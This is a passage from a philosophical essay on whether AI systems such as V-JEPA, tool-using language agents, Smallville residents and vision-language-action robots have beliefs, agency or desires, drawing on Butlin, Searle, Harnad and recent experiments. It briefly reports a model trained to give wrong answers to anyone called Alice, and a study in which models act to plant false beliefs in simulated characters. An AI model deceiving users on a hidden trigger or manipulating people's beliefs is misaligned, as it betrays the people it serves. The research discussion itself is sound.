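Video models that learn only by watching are in a position similar to the carried kitten's. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, V-JEPA, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA learned from videos with parts hidden, by predicting vectors that summarise the missing parts rather than their individual pixels. It had no captions or description of how objects behave.

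They tested it with the violation-of-expectation method, which psychologists use with infants. The researchers showed the model pairs of films that were alike except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They measured the model's "surprise" at each moment as the distance between the vector it predicted, *ẑ*, and the vector *z* for what the film actually showed:

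surprise = |*ẑ*₁ − *z*₁| + |*ẑ*₂ − *z*₂| + …

If the model predicted (0.2, 0.9) and the film gave (0.3, 0.4), its surprise would be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The vectors the model actually uses are much longer. The model counted as correct when its surprise was greater for the impossible film.

V-JEPA was right 98 per cent of the time on one set of films, and 66 and 62 per cent on two others. Untrained networks scored close to 50 per cent, as did two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when asked which film was impossible. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored over 70 per cent on each property tested in the first set. It did best on whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape, and worst on how they collide.

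This is good evidence that a system can learn from watching alone to expect hidden objects to keep existing, but not that V-JEPA understands physics in general. A V-JEPA model that had scored 98 per cent on the original set got only 54 per cent on Bordes and colleagues' harder films, which have realistic scenery and moving cameras. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, got 58 per cent.

Video of what a child sees may not be enough to teach a model physics. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50 per cent on the harder films. The researchers suggest that children may learn physics by relating their own movements to what they see, and that models may need a record of movement as well as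 video. This suggestion is attractive because the model, like the carried kitten, received the views without the movements that produced them. But all the models in the study learned by watching, so none was equivalent to the walking kitten. The failure could also have other causes, since 472 hours is far less than a child sees.

V-JEPA's surprise is also only a number that measures a mismatch, and a self-checkout registers mismatches too. V-JEPA's expectation that the ball will reappear is richer and was learned from a week of video, but the model used it only to make more predictions. It couldn't use the expectation to answer a question or choose where to look. A representationalist who requires beliefs to be available for reasoning and choice would probably say that V-JEPA represents the ball as still being there but doesn't believe that it is.

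In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers began to connect such expectations with movement. They first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a robot's actions would change a scene. The resulting system controlled robot arms in two laboratories without further training there, picking up and putting down objects to match a picture of the goal.

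The system trained on less than one hour of robot video for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video. This suggests that it learned much of what it needed by watching, and that a little information about movement let it use what it had learned. To know how much watching contributed, we would have to compare the system with one trained on the robot video alone. The robot video also came from an existing collection, so the system learned from recorded movements, not by trying them out. If that is enough to connect seeing with doing, then making the movements oneself may matter less than having a reliable record of which movements had which effects.

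### The closed box

A model that uses a photograph can find out where the apple is without being told, but a passive viewer can't do everything that a moving one can. Held pointed out that an animal that keeps track of its own movements can tell the changes it causes from those that happen anyway. If the left box looks bigger in a second photograph, either the box or the camera may have moved closer. A person who stepped forward knows which. A model has to work it out from the rest of the picture, which it often could, since the table would also look bigger if the camera had moved.

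A passive viewer also can't choose what to find out. If a photograph shows two closed boxes, a person in the room could lift a lid, but a vision-language model can at most say that it can't see inside and ask the user to open one. That would be a sensible way to deal with missing evidence, but the models that Asadi and colleagues tested usually failed to point out that the image itself was missing.

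## What tools add to a language model

A vision-language model shown a photograph of two closed boxes can only ask somebody to lift a lid, while a tool-using agent may have a command that lifts it. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and say it can give AI systems abilities that passive ones lack. Whether agency also gives them beliefs depends on what the tools change.

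### The loop

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, define an agentic language model as a language model plus a "harness", their word for scaffolding. The two typically work together like this:

1. The scaffolding gives the model a text containing the task, a list of commands and any notes from earlier work.
2. The model continues the text one token at a time, as it always does. The continuation may include a command in an agreed format.
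3. The scaffolding detects the command and runs it.
4. The scaffolding adds the result to the text.
5. The model continues from the longer text, either with another command or with a final answer.

Suppose a school kitchen uses an agent to make sure there are 40 apples for Friday's lunch, and the cook has told it that the left box is full. The model writes a command that looks up the left box in the stock record, and the result is "Left box: 0 apples". It looks up the right box, which is also empty. It then orders 40 apples from the supplier, saves a note of the order, and tells the cook that the left box was empty.

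One episode fits too many explanations to show that the agent found out the box was empty and ordered apples for that reason, though that is the natural way to describe what happened. Bennett gave the same warning about animals. We learn more by changing the record and running the task again.

| What the record returns | What the agent should do if it uses the record as information |
|---|---|
| 40 apples in the left box | Order nothing |
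| 15 in the left box, none in the right | Order 25 |
| None in the left box, 40 in the right | Order nothing, and send the cook to the right box |
| None in either, but a later delivery note lists 40 | Suspect that the record is out of date, and check |
| An error message | Try again or ask, without assuming that the box is empty |
| None in either, in different words | Order 40, as before |

A simple stock program that orders whatever is missing would pass the first three rows, and few people would credit it with beliefs. The fourth and fifth rows are harder because the right response depends on what the record is evidence of. Using the information for something unrelated to ordering would be even stronger evidence of belief. For example, if the cook asks where to put a dozen cabbages, an agent that has registered that the left box is empty can suggest that box.

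### What the loop supplies

A chatbot's reply affects the world only if somebody reads it, while the agent's order brings a van to the school. In Sellars's terms, the agent has an exit from language. It also has something like an entry, since it used the record to correct the cook's mistake without anyone telling it she was wrong. Shanahan said he would find talk of belief more compelling in a system that regularly consulted an outside source and corrected itself, as this agent does.

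The loop also lets the agent take steps that prepare for later ones. The agent looks up the right box, for example, to decide whether to order. The saved note lets a new session on Thursday start from the fact that apples are on their way, which a model without notes would have no record of. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) links the kind of agency that involves beliefs and intentions to capacities for planning, memory and learning, and treats language agents as one plausible route to it.

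Tools only partly serve as senses. Somebody typed the stock record, so if a kitchen assistant forgot to log a delivery, the agent will be wrong about the boxes. The agent is like a person who manages a warehouse by post, who can surely believe that a box is empty without ever having seen it. A scale under each box could update the record automatically, and then the number would depend on the apples without anybody reporting them.

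The agent may still have no wants of its own and nothing at stake. It doesn't go hungry if the children go without apples on Friday, but a chimpanzee that picks the wrong box misses a meal. The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* suggests that desires about the world must be built out of simpler desires, which systems with no "skin in the game", perhaps including language models, seem to lack. The commands in the scaffolding's list would not supply these simpler desires.

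### Beliefs in a text file

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents have beliefs according to most leading theories. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a language agent that has a written biography and runs on a version of GPT-3.5. The software around the model saves what the resident observes as English sentences in a memory file. The model rates each memory for importance, selects relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise. One resident's biography gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions.

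Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that an agent believes something when a sentence to that effect is in its memory file, and desires something when the file contains a sentence saying that it does. They then go through the theories:

- **Dispositionalism.** On Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, and one's other beliefs, were true. The party planner behaved in this way.
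- **Interpretationism.** Without the goal of a party, there is little to unify the resident's long series of conversations.
- **Representationalism.** Jerry Fodor required states that can be true or false, that cause things, and that largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. Sentences in the file can be true or false, and they affect what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agents' language of thought is English.

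They name two exceptions. Schwitzgebel's theory counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up belief, so agents without experiences would be borderline believers. Psychofunctionalists define belief by its role in a scientific theory of human cognition, and may conclude that language agents are too different from us internally to have beliefs.

The representationalist part of the argument needs more support than it gets. A sentence in a file can be true or false because English speakers have given its words a meaning, but the same is true of a sentence on a shopping list. The argument therefore has to rest on what the model does with the sentence. Suppose the file says that the left box is empty, but the scaffolding doesn't retrieve that sentence, and the agent sends a helper to fetch apples from the left box. People make similar mistakes, as when someone drives to a shop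 on a Monday even though she knows it is closed that day. But if the agent did this often, the sentence would be more like an unopened letter than a belief. For the sentence to count as a belief, the agent has to use it fairly reliably when it matters.

### Butlin on which systems act

The philosopher Patrick Butlin asks the prior question of whether AI systems act at all. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has a visual state that occurs when they are in view. Because the state occurs then and eating the pellets is rewarding, learning connects the state to pecking. For Dretske, the bird in that state believes that red pellets are in front of it.

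Butlin objects that this would make AlexNet, a neural network that labels pictures, an agent. AlexNet learned to produce the label "panda" in response to an internal state that correlates with pandas, but it isn't pursuing a goal. He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce outputs because of what they make possible later.

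Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has this feature. In one common method, the system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it does *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is its current situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

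Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for opening the left box and nothing for walking to it. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it opens the box, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate for opening rises to 0.5. The next time it walks to the box, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate for walking there rises to 0.225. Walking to the box has never earned a reward, but the robot now rates it above standing still because it leads to opening the box.

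Butlin concludes that systems trained in this way are agents, but that models trained only to predict text are not, because their outputs during training don't affect their next inputs. A system that has stopped learning still counts as an agent, since its history explains what it does. A system trained on labelled examples to copy an agent's behaviour would not count, because its training took no account of consequences. The same worry arises about language models trained on records of what people did, although Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can learn from text to represent properties of the people who wrote it.

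The copy is the hardest part of this view to accept, because it is odd to say that only one of two systems acts if both would send the same orders in every possible circumstance. In practice, though, a copy trained on a limited set of examples would probably go wrong somewhere the examples didn't cover, which is a good reason to test agents in unfamiliar situations.

On Butlin's view, connecting a tool to a model doesn't make the model an agent. If engineers attached the stock record to a model that had only predicted text, the model might place sensible orders, but they wouldn't be actions. Agency depends on whether the system has learned from the effects of its commands. That learning can take place in training, and van Duijn and colleagues note that developers use reinforcement learning to adapt how agents behave.

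Learning may also take place through notes. Butlin discusses this in *The agency in language agents*, a later paper that replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he writes that it isn't obvious that language agents are agents, since they select their outputs by querying a language model. According to the Sorbonne Université lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin counts Smallville's residents as agents because memory and reflection let them learn which outputs serve their goals. He is most confident about Reflexion, a design in which the agent evaluates its own attempts and uses the result in the next one.

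According to the slides, Butlin doubts whether these agents have desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but sees no good in doing so. The man's disposition combines with his beliefs to produce action, yet he seems to have no reason to turn the radios on. Butlin thinks a desire must play a role in practical reasoning, and that the agent must have acquired it through processes that tend to make its desires fit together. The residents of Smallville did not acquire their goals this way, because the designers fixed them.

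This leaves room for a middle position. Someone who accepts Dretske's account could say that Smallville's residents have beliefs, because their inner states guide what they do, and still agree with Butlin that the residents don't really want a party. Stalnaker defines belief in terms of desire, which would undermine this position unless a goal can stand in for a desire. A goal does seem able to do so when we only want to predict what a resident will do next.

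### Text in, text out, and other people's goals

One objection is that tools change nothing important, because the model still receives and produces text. If a program that invents stock records replaced the kitchen, the model would respond in the same way. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about robots, arguing that their cameras only send the computer more symbols.

But a brain receives only nerve impulses and would respond the same way if a scientist supplied them artificially, and we don't conclude from this that nobody has beliefs about boxes. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend an account on which a state is about boxes partly because it carries information about them, and in a real kitchen the number on the record goes up when someone fills a box. The invented kitchen shows that the agent can be fooled. The objection is stronger when applied to what the agent knows about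 apples, since its idea of an apple still comes mostly from what people have written.

Another objection is that the goals come from the prompt. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) identifies a sense of agency in which an agent acts for a purpose that matters to somebody else. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) says that an autonomous system may only pursue the goals it was given, whereas an agent can develop new ones along the way. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also deny that language models are autonomous agents.

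The kitchen agent adopted a goal that nobody gave it, to get 40 apples from the supplier, but only as a means to the lunch. A sceptic could fairly call this a plan rather than a new purpose. Still, a hired cook also gets her goals from the school, and she knows which boxes are empty. The ability to set one's own goals may matter a great deal for wanting something and for responsibility, but little for believing that a box is empty.

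A puppet is a more troubling comparison than a cook, because a puppet can move exactly as if it believed things. According to the Sorbonne slides, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose to exclude puppets with the condition that a thing has no mental states if somebody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. The puppeteer thinks about each movement of the puppet's arm, whereas nobody at the school or the AI company thought about ordering 40 apples on Wednesday. The condition seems to sort these cases correctly, but escaping it isn't enough to establish belief. A thermostat escapes it too, since its designer doesn't think about each time it switches on the heating.

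Another question is what has the beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex. The model does most of the processing, but the agent's beliefs are in the files, so the believer is the whole system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference. Butlin and a co-author ask which of the entities associated with a language model, if any, are minds. They think the serious candidates include a single running instance of a model, and a combination of an instance or a model with the character it presents to users.

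### Switching the tools off

Suppose the agent has just read that the left box is empty, and an engineer then disconnects its tools. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, stay the same. Does it still believe the box is empty?

1. If it believed this with the tools connected and stops when the engineer disconnects them, then belief depends on wiring outside the model.
2. If it believes this in both cases, then the tools helped it to form the belief and gave observers better evidence of it, but they were not what the belief consisted in.

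The second answer seems right at first. If the engineer leaves the text alone and only stops the scaffolding from running commands, the model's calculations stay the same until a result fails to arrive. It would write the same order for 40 apples, but the supplier wouldn't receive it. Scott Smith was in a similar position under curare, and he still believed that he needed air. If cutting the connection to his muscles didn't remove his beliefs, it is hard to see why cutting the connection to a supplier should remove the agent's.

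An externalist, who thinks that mental states can depend on things outside the thinker, can reply that wiring sometimes does matter. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. If so, Otto would lose some of his beliefs if somebody stole the notebook, even though his brain hadn't changed and the museum was still there.

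The reply is quite strong when applied to an agent's notes. If the only trace of Wednesday's order is a sentence in a file, and an engineer disconnects the file overnight, the agent has nothing left on Thursday to guide what it does about the order. Someone who thinks Otto has lost a belief should say the same of the agent. Critics of Clark and Chalmers will say that neither Otto nor the agent ever had the belief, and that both only knew where to look for the information.

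The argument from Otto's notebook has much less force for tools that send orders. Otto uses his notebook to reason, while the agent uses its link to the supplier only to send out the results. An externalist could compare a belief to a key's power to open a particular door, which the key loses when someone changes the lock, but this would imply that Smith lost his beliefs when the curare took effect. Tools that look things up fall somewhere in between. Without the stock record, the agent keeps what it has already read but can't find out that the cook has since refilled the box. Its belief gradually goes out of date, as a person's would after leaving the kitchen.

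Davidson, an externalist about meaning, held that thought requires a certain history. On this view, an agent that has dealt with the boxes in a particular kitchen has a better claim to be thinking about them than a model that never has. This is a reason to count past connections, but it doesn't show that the agent must still be connected to the boxes now. Butlin's criterion gives the same result, because a system counts as an agent if its outputs come from the right sort of learning, even if the learning has stopped.

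The argument compares one set of weights with and without tools, and most agents' weights have already been trained for tool use. A model trained only to predict text would need further training to use tools, and by Strawson's rule that training might amount to making a new agent. So the argument supports crediting an agent disconnected from its tools with whatever beliefs it has when connected. It doesn't show that every text-only model has beliefs, and it gives no reason to think that the connected agent has any.

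### Giving other characters beliefs

In most experiments on whether models understand belief, the models read a story and answer questions about it. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, required models to change what characters believed without speaking to them. They adapted a classic test in which Sally puts an object somewhere and Anne moves it while Sally is out. Usually the person taking the test watches this and says where Sally will look, but here the model had to cause Sally to be mistaken about where the object was.

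Each task gave the model a goal, such as making Liam believe, correctly, that Ava is in the break room. The model could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects between rooms and containers, and change an object's state, such as the temperature of a minibar. Characters did as they were told and believed whatever they had seen. To give a character a false belief about where a clock was, the model could let him see it go into the cupboard, send him away, and then take the clock out. Harder goals concerned what one character believed about another's beliefs, or combined up to three basic goals. There were 120 goals, each set in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks.

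The study tested six models and 40 people recruited online, who had first passed two simple tasks of the same type. Each person did 15 tasks by dragging things around a screen, which gave one human attempt at every task. GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and was the only model to outperform the people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from them. The people's results varied less across settings than GPT-5's did, which may mean that the models relied more on associations with particular words. People and models both did better when the goal was a true belief.

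For 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, Slater and colleagues also gave the models a version with questions. The model read a story in which the goal came about and had to say correctly who believed what. Their counts work out as follows:

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 77% | 80% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 81% | 48% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 81% | 36% |
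| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 84% | 34% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 10% | Under 1% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at saying what characters believed, but when it had to act to bring about those beliefs, it succeeded only about a third of the time. A model's correct answers about beliefs are therefore a poor guide to whether it can use the same information to plan. One explanation for the gap is that a model can answer each question separately, but when it acts it has to keep every part of the goal true at once.

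The reverse can also happen. GPT-5 brought about the right beliefs in 74 tasks for which it had got at least one question wrong. If its failures at answering and acting were unrelated, we would expect about 81 such tasks, so the count looks like chance. It isn't good evidence that GPT-5, like a chimpanzee, can do things it can't say. But we still need to explain why its failures at answering barely predicted its failures at acting. Slater and colleagues don't know, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make tasks in that form easier for them.

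Success at these tasks may not show a grasp of belief. The rule that characters believe what they last saw would be enough for many of them, as it may have been for the apes that watched the man and the haystacks. Slater and colleagues grant that models may use shortcuts, and that their study doesn't show how similar the models' methods are to people's. Still, the results make it difficult to say that the best models handle belief only as a topic of conversation, because a model that succeeds has to keep separate records of where the clock is and where Liam last saw it, and use both to choose its next command.

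This is also some evidence about the model's own beliefs, though only about a simulated clock. But the tasks leave out motives. The researchers never told the models why Liam should be wrong about the clock or changed the models' goals halfway through, and the characters never refused an instruction.

### A devaluation test for agents

Changing what the rat wanted is what made the devaluation experiments informative, and researchers could run a similar experiment on an agent:

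1. The agent supplies a kitchen using two commands with invented names, *velk* and *darp*. By trying them, it finds that *velk* brings apples and *darp* brings pears. No text in its training uses these names, so it can't be copying what people did with them.
2. The experimenters take both commands away. In a separate task that mentions neither command, some agents read that the coming week's guests can't eat apples. Others read that the guests can't eat pears.
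3. The commands come back, and the agents have to supply fruit for the guests. Each command now returns only the word "received", so the agents can't learn anything from what arrives.

The first group should use *darp* and the second *velk*. Both groups received equally bad news about fruit, so the news alone can't explain a difference between them. To choose correctly, an agent has to combine what it learned about the commands with what it read later about the guests.

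A third group could test Heyes and Dickinson's other criterion. For these agents, apples begin to arrive every morning whether or not they use *velk*, and an agent that used the command to get apples should stop using it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) discusses a similar definition, under which a system is an agent if it would act differently after learning that its decisions had different effects. It points out that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those for people. Psychologists do, however, already apply this condition to rats.

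The experimenters could also train a model on thousands of rewarded uses of *velk* and then repeat the test, as Adams did with rats that had earned 500 pellets. If the model kept using *velk* when the guests couldn't eat apples, it would have acquired something like a habit. Smith and colleagues draw a similar distinction for deception. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have a theory about what its owner will think, or may simply have learned that whining opens doors. They suggest checking what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. They think a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice was probably just producing a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

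An agent that writes out its reasoning could pass the main test quite easily, by writing down that *velk* brings apples and that these guests can't eat them. The result would still be useful, because researchers would know where to look. They could then edit the note to say that *velk* brings pears. If the agent switched commands, the note would have been functioning as a belief. They could also hide both the notes and the reasoning to see how much the agent could do without them.

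The comparison with rats doesn't extend to wants. Making the rat sick changed what it found attractive, but the news about the guests changes only what the task requires. So if an agent passed, that would be good evidence that it has a belief about what *velk* does, but almost no evidence that it cares about apples. Evidence about wants would have to come from choices that the task leaves open, as Smith and colleagues' triad of beliefs, desires and actions also suggests. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines verbal and behavioural tests of what a model prefers. If the two agreed in a wide range of situations, that would be stronger evidence than either alone.

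A short program could pass too, if it kept a table of what each command had delivered and a list of what the guests could eat. To tell such a program from a believer, researchers would have to test whether the agent can use the information in a different situation. They could tell the agent that a colleague issued *velk* by mistake that morning, and that a guest with an apple allergy is on her way to the kitchen. If the agent warned the guest, it would be using what it had learned about *velk* when it had no reason to issue the command. Nobody has shown that a rat can do this with what it knows about a lever.

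## Whether a robot body changes the answer

The kitchen agent could order apples but couldn't pick one up. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that nothing can believe anything unless it has a body that senses and moves. There are at least three different reasons for thinking so:

- **Contact.** A body connects a thinker to the things it thinks about. Light from the apple reaches its eyes, and its hand moves the apple.
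- **Skills.** Thought is built from bodily know-how, such as how to reach round an obstacle or grip something slippery.
- **Needs.** A living body has to eat and avoid injury, so a false belief can cost it something.

A robot with cameras and arms has contact with things and can learn some skills, but it doesn't obviously need anything.

### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that a robot body wouldn't help comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for which shapes to hand out in response to which others. Unknown to him, the shapes that come in are stories and questions about them, and his answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the Chinese.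 Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, or for any state that is about something, including belief.

Searle had in mind programs of the 1970s that answered questions about visits to restaurants, but he said that his argument didn't depend on their details. The argument seems to extend to language models, since a person with unlimited time could do a model's arithmetic on paper and get the same words.

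One response to Searle, the robot reply, is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can look around, walk and hammer nails. Searle remarked that anyone who gives this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough for a mind. So people who use the robot reply can't easily defend text-only models too, unless they think that text written by people who have seen apples gives a model enough contact with apples.

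Searle then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from its camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching shapes, so he concluded that the robot has no beliefs or similar mental states.

### Does it matter what the man knows?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a computer might have beliefs if it had the right causal connections to the world. A man passing symbols around inside a robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection, but it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong.

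Others think the causal route could work even with Searle inside the robot, whether or not he knows about it. The nerve cells behind a woman's eyes don't know that they carry information about an apple, but she sees the apple. Suppose someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers that it sees an old friend. If someone telephones Searle in the room and asks him the same question in English, he will describe four walls and a pile of notebooks. The robot's answer depends on what is in front of it, not on what Searle believes. The example shows that the robot's answers don't express Searle's beliefs, though it doesn't show that they express anyone else's.

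Searle considered the similar suggestion that the room as a whole understands Chinese. He replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so the whole system would be inside him. That reply is less effective against the robot, because its camera and arm would still be outside him.

Searle agreed that if a robot behaved like a person across a wide range of situations, it would be rational to think it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we learned that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols, we would regard the robot as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". He thought apes and dogs were different because we can't make sense of their behaviour without attributing mental states to them and because they are made of the same kind of stuff as we are.

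This seems to put too much weight on whether we can explain the behaviour in another way. If neuroscientists traced every step from a chimpanzee's eye to its hand, we wouldn't decide that it had no belief about the apple. Searle would answer that brains, unlike programs, have the causal powers that produce mental states. He allowed that other materials might have these powers, and compared this to the question of whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But we can test for photosynthesis by looking for its products, such as sugar, and nobody has a comparable test for the causal powers Searle had in mind.

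### Harnad's test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) accepts Searle's argument against programs that only converse, but thinks it fails against a robot that sees. He points out that Searle has to do everything the machine does without seeing. If Searle receives only the symbols that come out of the camera, he leaves out the step where the machine turns light into symbols. If he does that step too, by looking at the objects himself, he sees them.

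This is a good objection to Searle's proof, but it doesn't show that the robot sees anything. Harnad thinks a system's words have to be built up from its ability to pick out the things they name, which was also his solution to the symbol grounding problem. He doesn't claim that adding a sensor is enough, and says that simple ones, such as the light sensors that open a bank's doors, may not be.

Harnad therefore proposed a stricter version of Turing's test. To pass the Total Turing Test, a robot has to do everything people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way nobody can tell apart from a person's. Harnad argues that we have no better reason than this kind of behaviour to think other people have minds. But he doesn't think passing would prove that the robot had a mind, and Harnad (2011), in *Consciousness Online*, denies that passing would imply understanding by definition. He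 holds that understanding a sentence also feels like something, and that no test of behaviour can show that a robot feels.

The test is too demanding to be a requirement for belief. A chimpanzee would fail it because it can't talk, and the man with ALS would have failed it because he couldn't move. Harnad considers a similar point about blind people, and says researchers should first try to model the normal case. That is reasonable advice for engineers, but failing a test built around the normal case is weak evidence that something has no beliefs.

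In 1991 Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass Turing's written test without the abilities needed to pass the robotic one. He pointed out that many species can act without language, but he knew of none that has language and can't act. He found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects indefinitely from "hearsay". Chatbots have made this much easier to imagine. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, but still denies that it understands. He suggests that features of language itself, which show up in very large amounts of text, help explain its success.

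### How a language model moves an arm

Engineers now build robots around vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and produce movements. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the output as a special type of language, made up of commands that steer a robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. It works roughly like this:

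1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and a prompt. The prompt gives the whole task, such as cleaning the kitchen, and the next step, such as opening the fridge door. A person or a second model writes the next step.
2. Another model can add a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. This can show details that are hard to put into words, such as how to hold the door handle.
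3. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, processes the images and the text together.
4. A smaller network connected to it starts with random numbers and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a plan of 50 tiny movements. On most of the robots, this covers one second.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, and the model makes a new plan from new images.

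Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible, on average, over the recordings:

log π(*a* | *o*, *C*).

Here *a* is the series of movements in the recording, *o* is what the robot had just sensed, *C* is the prompt, and π is the probability the model gives to those movements. A text-only model learns in much the same way, but predicts the next word instead of movements. The large network also learns to predict movements coded as tokens.

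π0.7 learned mainly by copying, which by Butlin's criterion isn't enough to make a system an agent. But its training also contained information about how well the movements had worked, because some recordings came from an earlier model that had learned from rewards, and people labelled recordings for quality and marked the mistakes. π0.7 didn't get this information by trying the movements itself.

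These robots learn language and pictures first and movement last, so their grasp of words can't originally have been built from bodily skills. A child, by contrast, handles things before she talks, and Harnad thinks that sensorimotor abilities also came before language in evolution. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, thought that human understanding depends on intuition and an unspoken background that explicit rules can't capture. A robot's skill at gripping a peeler isn't stored as explicit rules either, so his objection applies less directly to these systems than to the programs of the 1960s and 1970s.

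Evidence from people and animals also counts against the claim that thought has to be built from skills. The two children with spinal muscular atrophy who had the least movement reasoned well, and the carried kitten may have seen the drop without having learned to step back from it. Someone could reply that those children had a few skills, such as directing their eyes. But a robot that opens fridges has more skills than that, at least if we count skills by the number of things it can move.

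### What the robots can do

Developers' own tests give some idea of how reliable such robots are. *LM-X* (2026) reports seven tasks on four kinds of robot, including arranging tableware and placing a water bottle with two arms. The researchers trained each model they compared on demonstrations of the tasks, then gave it 20 attempts at each task. Their own model succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50.7 per cent for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and 36.4 per cent for π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7.

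Performance can fall sharply when the task is new. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports that a model in simulated kitchens succeeded at 80.8 per cent of single tasks and 60.0 per cent of combined tasks that it had trained on, but 30.6 per cent of combined tasks that it had not. The first drop may only reflect that longer tasks offer more chances to fail. The second is more interesting, because a creature that knows where things are and what they do should be able to use that knowledge in a new order. Still, some new combinations may need harder movements.

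Some models handle novelty better on real robots. The model in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) scored 92.5 per cent on short tasks like those in its training and 82.5 per cent on long tasks that differed from them, some of which replaced every object with an unfamiliar kind. The researchers ran each task only ten times and gave partial credit on the long ones, so clearing two of three things off a table counted as about two-thirds of a success.

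### A robot reaches for the left box

Suppose a robot sees someone put an apple in the left box, hears the instruction to fetch the apple, and reaches for the left box. A chimpanzee's reach was good evidence of belief because researchers could vary the circumstances and rule out other explanations, and they can do the same with a robot.

A robot may act from habit. Ai and colleagues say that if a robot always does the same thing in a certain scene during training, the model often ignores the instruction and repeats what it has seen. Their recordings showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and they told π0.7 to do the reverse. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings only showed the opposite. π0.7 did much better at this than their earlier models. These tests resemble the ones that separate a goal-directed rat from an overtrained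 one, except that the experimenters changed the instruction, whereas the rat tests change what the animal wants.

It may also be responding only to what it can see. If the boxes are open, the robot can look at the apple all the way to the box. A better test would close the lids and, in some trials, swap the boxes while the robot watches. π0.7 can use up to six earlier images from each camera, one second apart, and Ai and colleagues report that it did as well on tasks that require memory as models specially trained for some of those tasks. But those images cover only a few seconds. A chimpanzee can sleep for an hour and still know where the apple is, while this robot would need some other record, such as a note.

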